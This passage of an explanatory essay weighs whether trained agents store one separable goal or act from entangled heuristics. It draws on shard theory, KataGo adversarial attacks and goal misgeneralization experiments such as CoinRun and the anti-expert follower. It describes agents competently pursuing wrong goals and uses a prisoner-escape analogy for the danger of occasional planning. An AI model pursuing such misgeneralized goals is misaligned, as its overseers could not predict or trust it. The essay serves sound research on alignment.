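Sohl-Dickstein, by contrast, expects systems to behave in more self-undermining ways as they become more intelligent. His 2023 "hot mess" essay argues that the usual fear of a superintelligence pursuing the wrong goal assumes "supercoherence", or behaviour far more coherent than that of any human or human institution. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. When the language models of the time did something unexpected, it was usually poorly thought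 out and dependent on minor details such as the phrasing of the request, and almost never in pursuit of some other clear goal. He also argues more generally that acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. He supported his view with a small survey, and Hägele and colleagues later tested it by measuring models' errors.

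The argument from complexity is weaker than it looks because it partly assumes that learned objectives are entangled. Consistency gets harder with complexity mainly when nothing in the system enforces it. A planner that scores every outcome with one stored function is automatically consistent, however complex its world model is.

Sohl-Dickstein also points out that a less coherent system may still be more effective. He treats effective capability as roughly total capability multiplied by the share that the system applies coherently. If total capability grows tenfold while that share falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effective capability still grows fivefold. He thinks the risks from incoherent systems are more like industrial accidents, and that these systems' faults would be obvious throughout development, whereas a supercoherent system might seem cooperative until its goal and ours diverged. He allows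 that the trend might reverse if sufficiently intelligent systems examined their own behaviour and made it more coherent.

Udell expects something like that reversal, and describes it as negotiation between shards. A person whose shards negotiate badly might alternate between binge drinking and carefully avoiding the bar. Most of the person's shards favour avoiding anything associated with alcohol, but a drinking shard takes over once a drink is in sight. A person whose shards negotiate better might turn down the best law school because it could make them more selfish. Udell argues that if shards negotiated perfectly, their joint behaviour would resemble maximizing a single blended utility function. Turner also thinks many shard-based agents would eventually become utility maximizers if they had enough time and ability to modify themselves.

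Even then, behaviour off-distribution would be hard to predict. On Udell's account, the shards look for a common policy that satisfies each of them in the situations where it is active. Many policies could do that and still differ in situations that activate none of the shards. An agent could therefore become coherent without its training determining what it does in wholly unfamiliar conditions.

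### Whether shard theory predicts anything

Critics say shard theory is too vague to test, since it has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. The vote formula has the same weakness. Anyone who can choose the heuristics and weights after seeing what a model does can fit almost any behaviour, just as one can always find a utility function that a bottle cap maximises. No observation could count against shard theory if it amounts to the view of someone Carlsmith describes, who says a trained model is a tangle that reliably gets high reward in training but who refuses to predict anything more.

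Turner has conceded that the theory is not ready for precise predictions, and that calling it a "theory" may have been a mistake. But Turner and others who work on it do make informal predictions:

- An agent will competently pursue different goals in different contexts.
- Past rewards show which goal a situation will activate. For the mouse, it should matter whether the cheese is near the top-right corner.
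- Each goal depends on smaller circuits that researchers can alter separately.
- Simple agents will learn many proxies for reward, and perhaps some useless tics.
- Researchers can learn to predict how a change in the rewards an agent receives will change its goals.

The second prediction matters most for the complaint about vagueness because it ties the weights to the training history. A researcher who knows that history can estimate the weights before testing the agent, and the test can show that the estimate is wrong. Turner did roughly this for the real maze network, predicting that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right five-by-five region and look for cheese there, but would sometimes go directly to the cheese. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner, writing as TurnTrout, explained that team members had each recorded predictions throughout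 the project to guard against hindsight bias, and invited readers to do the same before seeing the results.

Udell contrasts the theory with the rival views that an agent learns a single proxy more or less at random and that it always aims at reward itself. A network with one stored goal that directed its behaviour in every context would count against the first and fourth predictions. Udell also says the theory does not explain well why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they get older. The brain's reward circuitry should not get better at identifying which thoughts were to blame, and people sometimes learn long after a mistake, without any new reward or punishment. Before the planned experiments, Udell thought shard theory would probably not work out.

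## The view that behaviour alone cannot tell the two apart

The two pictures seem to make opposite predictions about how an agent behaves when conditions change. A third position accepts these predictions as tendencies but denies that anyone can infer from an agent's behaviour which picture fits it. On this view, an agent with only heuristics can competently pursue a wrong goal, and an agent with a fixed goal and a powerful search can fail in ways that look mindless. Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour would fit many different goals.

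### A wrong goal without a search

A thought experiment from 2020 uses Lunar Lander, a simple game in which an agent fires two thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad. Two flags mark the pad, but suppose that in training the pad is also always red. The trained agent might then consist of three rules:

- If there is red ground to the left, fire the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right at 50.
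- If there is red ground to the right, fire the left at 50 per cent and the right at 45.
- If there is red ground directly below, fire both at 35 per cent.

Programmers call this structure a switch statement, in which the program checks which case applies and runs the matching instructions. The lander doesn't generate plans or score outcomes, but over a landscape with a blue pad and a red crater, it steers smoothly into the crater. Someone who saw only the flight would describe it very well by saying that the lander wants to reach red ground. Some people call this kind of failure malign generalization. Like goal misgeneralization, it need not involve a search.

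One objection is that the lander is an optimizer, with an objective that the switch statement selects. On this view, piecewise objectives are natural enough, and researchers could easily read them by looking inside the network. The reply is that the lander is like someone told to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent an objective function for this person, as we could for the bottle cap, but it would add no information to the instructions.

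Another objection is that three rules can land a toy spacecraft but could never do anything dangerous, because robust skill requires search. Defenders of the example answer that each rule could call an elaborate subroutine, such as one that proves theorems or finds the fastest route to Paris. Some of these subroutines might well search, but the fault would still lie in the outer rules that decide which one to run. Critics think this concedes too much. They would still call an agent an optimizer if it cried when in pain, grinned when it saw an attractive mate, and in every other situation searched for the action likely to give it the most grandchildren.

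Systems that differ psychologically can still be about equally dangerous. For example, one prisoner might think about escape all day, another might live normally but plan an escape for an hour each evening, and a third might never plan but would walk through an open door. The evening planner is psychologically more like the prisoner who never plans, but from the guards' point of view he is about as dangerous as the one who thinks about escape all day. A system that runs mostly on heuristics could similarly be dangerous if a modest share of its behaviour came from real planning towards a bad goal.

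The lander is also less entangled than it looks. If an engineer replaced its detector for red with a detector for blue, it would steer towards blue with the same skill. It therefore has something close to a separable objective without doing any search, much like a thermostat. A lander that had learned separate rules for each kind of terrain might fly the same path into the crater, but it would have no single part that an engineer could replace to change its target. The example shows only what is possible, but it follows that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is not enough to infer a search or a stored goal.

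### A fixed goal and a search that fails

The opposite case has happened with KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A search then tries promising moves and replies, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. About 64 visits are enough for KataGo to be superhuman.

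KataGo's search has one fixed target, winning, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that beats it. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, used KataGo's network to predict its replies, and learned only from its own side of the games. When KataGo played without search, the first version of the adversary won 99.9 per cent of games by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing at such moments, that version lost all 1,000 games.

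The researchers then trained another adversary, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 test games against the protected version of KataGo without search. Against the unprotected version, it won 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits per move, 82 per cent at 1 million and 72 per cent at 10 million, though the last two figures come from only 50 games each. A search of 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

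The adversary plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it without a computer's help to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. For most of a typical losing game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the ring of stones was captured.

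KataGo has a fixed goal, but its knowledge consists partly of context-bound heuristics. People who saw only these games might conclude that it has no goal, only habits that an odd pattern can disrupt, like the digger wasp's nesting routine. KataGo's creator explains KataGo's mistake in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group of stones is safe if it encloses two real "eyes", which are empty points that the opponent can't fill. By a common rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in the games KataGo plays against itself, so its network extrapolates from ordinary ones and gets them wrong. Searching harder only partly makes up for the bad estimates.

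From December 2022, Wu started 0.08 per cent of KataGo's training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against a newer network that used just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested more defences by training a new attacker against each defended program. The table gives the results of these attacks. The 27 per cent figure for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*.

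| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on some ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more of them | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network with more search | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| A version trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
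| A program built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attacks in the table still capture rings, and the rings' differences in size and shape hardly matter to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness. In their "gift attack", KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The attack won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The network's input marks the forbidden moves, but its predictions for these positions stay the same under a different repetition rule.

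More recently, Ju, Wu and colleagues reduced the problem in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* by combining transformer layers, which can relate distant points on the board, with the usual layers that process small neighbourhoods. The estimated chance of a successful ring attack fell from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent, but they measured this on 24 existing games, and earlier defences also did well against old attacks. The KataGo project released its first official transformer models in July 2026 and added transformers to its training run in August. These models are stronger than its earlier networks, but the earlier networks' gains in strength didn't protect them from newly trained attackers. In the Go Magic interview, Wu said that hand-made examples had corrected the vast majority of the misjudged positions, but that the underlying problem was "still unsolved".

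Engineers built KataGo's search and chose its target, so we can learn little from its failures about what training produces by itself. But the failures show that incompetence in an unfamiliar situation is poor evidence that a system has no goal.

### One policy, many goals

We can naturally describe the lander's mistake in two ways. Its goal may be to reach the landing pad, and it mistakes red ground for the pad, or its goal may be to reach red ground, which it identifies correctly. Both descriptions fit every flight, because we can offset a change in the goal we attribute to the lander by changing how well we think it pursues that goal.

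In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how a machine could infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and proved that this freedom is almost unlimited. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that, paired with that reward function, is compatible with the policy. They prove this by choosing the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π.

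Suppose a mouse meets two forks. At fork 1 the cheese is on the left and the corner is on the right. At fork 2 they are the other way round. The mouse goes right at fork 1 and left at fork 2, so it heads for the corner both times. All of these pairs produce that policy:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the path with the highest score | 1 for the corner path, 0 for the cheese path |
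| Takes the path with the lowest score | −1 for the corner path, 0 for the cheese path |
| Finds the path with the highest score, then confuses left and right | 0 for the corner path, 1 for the cheese path |
| Ignores scores, goes right at fork 1 and left at fork 2 | 0 for both paths |

The pair in the top row resembles a separable objective, and the pair in the bottom row resembles a set of habits with no goal. Watching the mouse in more mazes wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

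Occam's razor, which tells us to prefer the simplest pair, does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function recovers the policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. But some absurd pairs can be built from the policy with a few extra instructions, so they are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does.

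Suppose the shortest description of a policy takes 10,000 bits and each of these conversions adds at most 100. Then no compatible pair can be shorter than 9,900 bits, and the absurd pairs need at most 10,100, so a sensible pair can be at most 200 bits shorter than an absurd one. Simplicity is even less help in telling a goal from its opposite. Both reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner seek low scores instead of high ones changes the total length by only a few bits.

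Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, for humans, the sensible pair is probably longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify every bias and its strength. This is a conjecture, and it applies less well to our mouse. "Plan the shortest route to the corner" may be close to the shortest description of a corner-seeking policy. In that case, a preference for simplicity would allow the sensible pair but not single it out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring an agent's goals requires assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply them. People usually agree about what others want because they share many of these assumptions.

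### Whether goals can be measured at all

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) take the argument further and conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. One definition they criticize, by MacDermott and colleagues, treats a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming it maximizes that function. This gives odd results in special cases. If a maze contains no cheese, no route reaches any, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as possible at reaching cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard think such cases are easy to repair.

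They consider it much harder to say which goal an agent has. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It might also want to keep the cheese from another mouse. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals, for instance by swapping the cheese for a different kind, but finer distinctions always remain. Adding a second mouse makes the problem harder because each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

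Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the system solves the problem, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal and a goal may depend partly on the world outside. For example, a mouse that searches for something yellow may in effect be searching for cheese. They also cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues on real mice, whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, and infer that an animal may not need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it. In their own experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two point-classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that goals are not directly encoded.

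This small test is weak support for such a broad conclusion, because the networks only sorted points and never pursued anything. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that the failure may be due to the classifier's own inductive bias. Their point about fine distinctions is stronger, and it counts against any claim that a mouse has the goal "cheese" if the claim doesn't specify a range of situations. But they are open to the view that measures of goal-directedness are useful, provided researchers state their assumptions. Testing which of two stated hypotheses better predicts a mouse's turns doesn't require a measure of goals that is free of assumptions.

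### Predictions made in advance

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem assumes that the observer knows the whole policy, which nobody does for a real agent. An observer who has watched a mouse in 50 mazes still has to predict what it will do in the next one. If the observer assumes the mouse plans a route to the corner, the prediction is that it will head for the corner again. The planner that ignores rewards yields no prediction, because it is only a copy of the policy, and the observer can't fill in the entry for the next maze until the mouse has run it. Accounts that explain past behaviour equally well can therefore differ in how well they predict.

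Suppose the next maze has ten forks with two paths each, so the mouse could make 1,024 different sequences of turns. An account that fits all of them equally well gives each one a probability of 1/1,024, however well it explains the mouse's route afterwards. Another account predicts each turn with 90 per cent confidence. If all ten predictions are correct, it gave the actual sequence a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is roughly 357 times as high.

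Some ambiguity remains even then. A mouse that likes the corner and chooses well makes the same turns as one that hates the corner and always chooses badly, so behaviour cannot separate them. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to give the mouse what it likes, but not for someone who only wants to predict where it will go. Similarly, a set of habits that matched a planner's choices in every situation would pass every behavioural test for planning. But the habits would have to match the planner even in situations where training never pushed them to, which becomes less plausible as the tests become more varied.

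What a test can establish depends on how differently the two pictures predict its result. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | separable) / P(result | entangled).

Suppose we start by treating the separable and entangled pictures as equally likely, and the mouse then runs competently to the corner of a new maze. If this result has a probability of 0.8 under the separable picture and 0.6 under the entangled one, the probability of the separable picture rises from 50 to 57 per cent. Suppose instead that the mouse changes its choice when the straight-line distance to the cheese changes but the number of steps stays the same. We might give this result a probability of 0.1 under the separable picture, to allow for a planner whose search sometimes misses the shortest path, and 0.6 under the entangled one. The probability of the separable picture then falls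 from 50 to 14 per cent.

Outweighing that single result would take seven independent results of the weaker kind. In practice it might take many more, because several runs by one trained mouse in similar mazes are far from independent. These probabilities are only illustrative. People who disagree about the pictures will also disagree about the probabilities, which is another reason to record them before the test.

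### Changing what an outcome is worth

Animal psychologists faced a similar problem with rats that press a lever for food. A rat may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it, or because earlier rewards built a habit of pressing whenever the lever is there. In either case, the rat presses while it likes the food. Psychologists distinguish the two cases with outcome devaluation, which makes the food unattractive without giving the rat any new experience of pressing.

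The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran the classic version in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. With the lever absent, the experimenters then made each rat averse to one of the two foods by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it ate that food. Finally, they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced food. Rats averse to the food they used to earn pressed less than rats averse to the free food.

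Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. The rats had never felt sick as a result of pressing, so the treatment hadn't punished the habit. No food arrived during the final test, so they couldn't learn then that pressing now led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with the food's new value. Adams later found that rats with much more training kept pressing even after they became averse to the food, as expected of a habit. Either mechanism can therefore produce the same action, and the amount of training can determine which one does.

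A trained network doesn't get sick, so an experimenter would have to change the value of the cheese in some other way. One option is to train the mouse briefly in an open arena where touching cheese reduces its reward, and then test it in mazes without further training. If the extra training changes a single stored value, the mouse should start avoiding cheese in every maze. If the mouse has separate habits for approaching cheese in corridors, it should keep many of them.

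Neither result would be conclusive. A network with a stored goal might learn only that cheese is bad in open arenas. An agent whose heuristics favour actions according to their predicted outcomes could respond to devaluation much as the rats did, while pursuing different goals in different contexts. A better experiment would devalue an outcome in one context and test the agent in several others, including some that seem to activate a different goal.

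The table lists this test with other possible observations. Replacing an internal target requires changing the network itself, so it is more than a behavioural test.

| Observation | Separable picture expects | Entangled picture expects | Diagnostic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent competently reaches a wrong goal in one new situation | Often | Fairly often | Low |
| The agent fails badly against a rare trick | Possible if its knowledge has gaps | Possible if its heuristics misfire | Low |
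| Straight-line distance changes and path length does not | The same choice, apart from search errors | A different choice in some mazes | High |
| A wall blocks the usual route | The best detour, or a switch to another valued outcome | Mixed results, with some agents stuck at the wall | Moderate |
| The agent repeatedly turns back without learning anything new | Rare | More common where habits conflict | Moderate to high |
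| Training in one context makes an outcome less valuable | Changed choices in every context | Changes mainly in similar contexts | Moderate to high |
| Past rewards predict which goal each new situation activates | No, once the stored values are known | Yes | High if researchers record the prediction first |
| An experimenter replaces an internal target | All the agent's skill serves the new target | Partial redirection or a loss of skill | High |

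## Whether misgeneralizing agents follow one consistent wrong goal

Most of the experiments that people usually cite as evidence for the separable picture show an agent competently reaching a wrong goal in a situation that training never contained. Both the separable and entangled pictures allow for that. To tell them apart, we need to know what else the agent did and whether a few simple rules would have produced the same behavior.

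### The agent that runs past the coin

In CoinRun, another Procgen game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the monsters.

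In *CoinRun*, an agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested one such agent on 50,000 new levels, and it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. A program that moved right at random, with some jumps, got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the trained agent's small advantage plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava. Armstrong and one co-author were at Aligned AI, a company whose own method reached 71.70 per cent. Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by making the coin invisible. Their agents' average reward hardly changed, so seeing the coin had almost no effect on where the agents went.

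*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) draws the same conclusion from a formal definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would change its behaviour once something else guaranteed that outcome. The usual CoinRun agent heads for the end of the level even when it is guaranteed to get the coin, so it did not intend to get the coin. This rules out getting the coin as the agent's goal but doesn't show that it has another one.

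A little variety in the coin's position during training changes the result. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2 per cent of training levels placed it randomly. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, and their agents then collected coins anywhere. Both groups trained these agents on the varied levels from the start. The results therefore show which policies training selects, but they are not evidence that a finished agent stores a target that someone could easily switch from "end of level" to "coin".

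The evidence so far is also consistent with a few heuristics, such as running right and jumping when something is in the way. Langosco and colleagues gave their agents no memory, so each move depended only on the current image. This is consistent with simple rules, though a network could in principle plan from a single image too. An agent that planned how to get as far right as possible would behave much like one that followed these heuristics. Their behavior would differ in a level where the only way to the right begins with a stretch to the left, but none of these CoinRun studies reports such a test.

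### Two proxies in one network

The CoinRun agents had one part, the critic, that looks like a place to store a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a shared network with two outputs. The "actor" gives the probability of each action. The "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come, and training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate. After training, only the actor chooses moves.

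Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the end wall was made permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, the agent would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got that far.

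So one network had learned two proxies, "be at the wall" and "move right", and neither was the coin. Someone who took the critic to be the network's stored goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour. This counts against the simplest version of the separable picture, in which a trained network has one internal standard of what is worth reaching and everything else serves that standard. It doesn't refute the separable picture as a whole, since the actor might store its own goal.

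Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the coin may not register in the relevant part of a CoinRun agent's network. They let the agent hand control to an expert whenever its action probabilities looked uncertain. It asked for help mostly at the far right wall and rarely at the misplaced coin. In training, the level had ended as soon as the agent reached the wall, so remaining there was unfamiliar.

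Trinh and colleagues also trained a separate program to decide when the expert should take over. When given the game's images, this program called the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps with a coin in view and never without one. When given only the features in the agent's second-to-last layer, it called the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with a coin in view and 13.4 per cent without one, mostly near ledges. They conclude that those features do not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, and earlier layers might still detect it. If they are right, changing a stored target could not redirect this agent to the coin, because the network has no concept of a coin to use as the new target.

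### Keys, shields and a harmful guide

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent in a maze collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and is rewarded only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that went after every key did well. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them and the delay reduced its time-discounted reward.

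The researchers describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent could be a planner that overvalues keys, or it could have a strong attraction to keys and a weaker one to chests. Its response to the inventory display favours the attraction explanation. The game shows the keys the agent is carrying in the top right of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. A rule of moving towards anything that looks like a key would produce this behaviour. A planner could do the same if it mistook the display for part of the maze, since without memory it could not learn from its failed attempts. The attraction explanation doesn't require assuming that mistake.

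Shah and colleagues found a similar mixture in a grid game. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. They trained it in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, and then let it run for 200 steps. In the longer runs it had often destroyed all the monsters by the later steps, so shields were useless, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its behaviour fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. This could come from fixed values for shields and apples, or from a shield habit that weakens when no monster is in sight.

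In their best-known example, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner left. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following and did far worse than if it had moved at random. It could have noticed the errors, because its latest reward was among its inputs. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure.

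This agent was more skilled than the CoinRun one because it could get around obstacles and remember a route. It kept following the anti-expert even as it lost reward, which is strong evidence that it was pursuing neither reward nor the correct order. But two heuristics, "follow the partner" and "repeat the route once the partner has gone", could explain its behavior. Training had encouraged the network to keep track of the partner by scoring it on predicting the partner's position. A planner that valued being near the partner would also have followed the anti-expert.

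The language model case looks even more like a habit. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021, ten worked examples of a computer evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In every example, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher asked the right number of questions when an expression had one or three unknowns, but it still asked one when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered correctly only after the user had replied. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. A rule that the first reply is always a question fits the results just as well, and a stored goal doesn't seem to add anything to that explanation.

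None of these studies set out to settle whether misgeneralizing agents follow one consistent wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues state that their work "does not demonstrate or address" learned optimizers of the kind Hubinger and colleagues described. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples give little idea of how often it happens.

Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal-directed behaviour has a similar limit. They tried it on paths they had scripted in a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a path that headed for the wrong square a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, and a path of mostly random moves about 7 per cent. But the test compared goal-directed agents only with very simple goalless policies, lookup tables that could react only to the type of cell directly ahead, such as a wall or an empty square. Even the habit-driven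 mouse, which prefers openings that lead up and right, uses more information than that. The test can therefore distinguish competent movement from mostly random movement, but a good set of heuristics would probably pass as a goal.

### One score for every object

Testing an agent in a single situation can't show whether it pursues the same goal across situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested each agent in hundreds of situations. They used 8-by-8 mazes seen from above, containing objects with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step. They first trained 12 agents on one object each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different second object, which added 96 agents for a total of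 108. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps.

Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on, and ran each agent in 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two rewarding objects, so they might have chosen erratically or pursued only whatever looked most like their latest goal.

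For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object one score, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor, and all scores are shifted so that its score is zero. Suppose an agent that could reach a red cross or a blue ring reaches the cross in 60 mazes out of 100, the ring in 20 and neither in 20. If we compare two outcomes at a time and ignore the third, the cross beats each of the others 75 per cent of the time, and the ring ties with "neither". A 75 per cent chance corresponds to a lead of 191 points, so the cross scores 191 and the ring 0. If other pairs give a black plus sign a score of 100, the formula predicts that the agent will choose the cross over the plus 63 per cent of the time, even if nobody has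 tested those two together.

No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses. To test whether scores could describe the agents' choices, the researchers fitted them to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. On average, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That average covers almost 300 agents, including others that trained with a worthless second object in the maze. It excludes near-ties, in which the agent's rates of reaching the two objects differed by less than 10 percentage points.

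A low score is harder to interpret because it can reflect either a lack of interest or a capability failure. Most objects scored below zero on average, so the agents were more likely to run out of time than to reach them. The method treats running out of time as a preference for nothing, but an agent that got stuck against a wall whenever a green circle appeared would get the same score for green circles as one with no interest in them.

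Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature showed what each agent had picked up from training:

- Some features are more salient than others, meaning that training attaches value to them more readily. Shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the walls, the weakest.
- Early goals persist. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds.
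- A feature that both goals share gains value and leaves less for the others. After training on a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly strengthened the attraction to red. The agent valued crosses much less than one that had trained only on the red cross.
- Order matters when the two goals share a feature, and has no strong effect otherwise.

The preference for shape may not be general. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Both studies used convolutional networks, so even the same broad type of network can favour different features.

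### Predicting the scores from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, w, and simulates how training would change w.

1. Describe each object by its features, φ, which mark its colour and shape. Its value is v = φ · Sw. The matrix S records how salient each feature is and how far training on one feature spills over to others. It is the same for every agent.
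2. Start every agent with the same small initial values.
3. Simulate the first stage of training. The probability p of reaching the goal rather than nothing is e^v / (1 + e^v). Adjust w in small steps to increase p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The second term rewards some randomness, and τ sets how much. Without it, the goal's value would grow forever. With it, the value levels off at 1/τ.
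4. Simulate the second stage in the same way, starting from where the first one ended.
5. For a test maze with objects a and b, predict the three outcomes by applying a softmax to v_a, v_b and 0.
6. Compare the predictions with what the agents did, adjust S, τ and the initial value to reduce the error, and repeat.

A small example shows why this reproduces the patterns above. Suppose τ is 2/3, so training raises the goal's value to 1.5. Suppose also that all features start at 0 and that there is no spillover between them. Training then divides each increase between the goal's two features in proportion to their salience. Let crosses have a salience of 2, and red and diamonds a salience of 1 each.

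Training on a red cross adds 1 to crosses and 0.5 to red. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, red and diamonds each get 0.75. A red cross is then worth 0.75, so the second stage adds only another 0.75, with 0.5 going to crosses and 0.25 to red.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

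Suppose the agent is now in a maze with a blue cross and a blue diamond, where blue is worth nothing. If it trained on the diamond first, it should reach the diamond 44 per cent of the time and the cross 35 per cent, even though its latest training rewarded a cross. If it trained in the reverse order, it should reach the cross 51 per cent of the time and the diamond 31 per cent. If the two goals had shared no feature, the training order would have made no difference in this example.

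The same pattern occurs in animal learning, where psychologists call it blocking. An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone later added to the light.

The next table compares the full method with simpler ones across all 298 agents. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so lower is better. The methods in the bottom two rows fit values to each agent's own test results, so those rows are limits rather than predictions.

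| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Treat all three outcomes as equally likely | 0.368 |
| Use only the last training stage | 0.204 |
| Use both stages but ignore their order | 0.153 |
| Full latent policy gradients method | 0.151 |
| Best fit with one value per feature for each agent | 0.125 |
| Best fit with one score per object for each agent | 0.092 |

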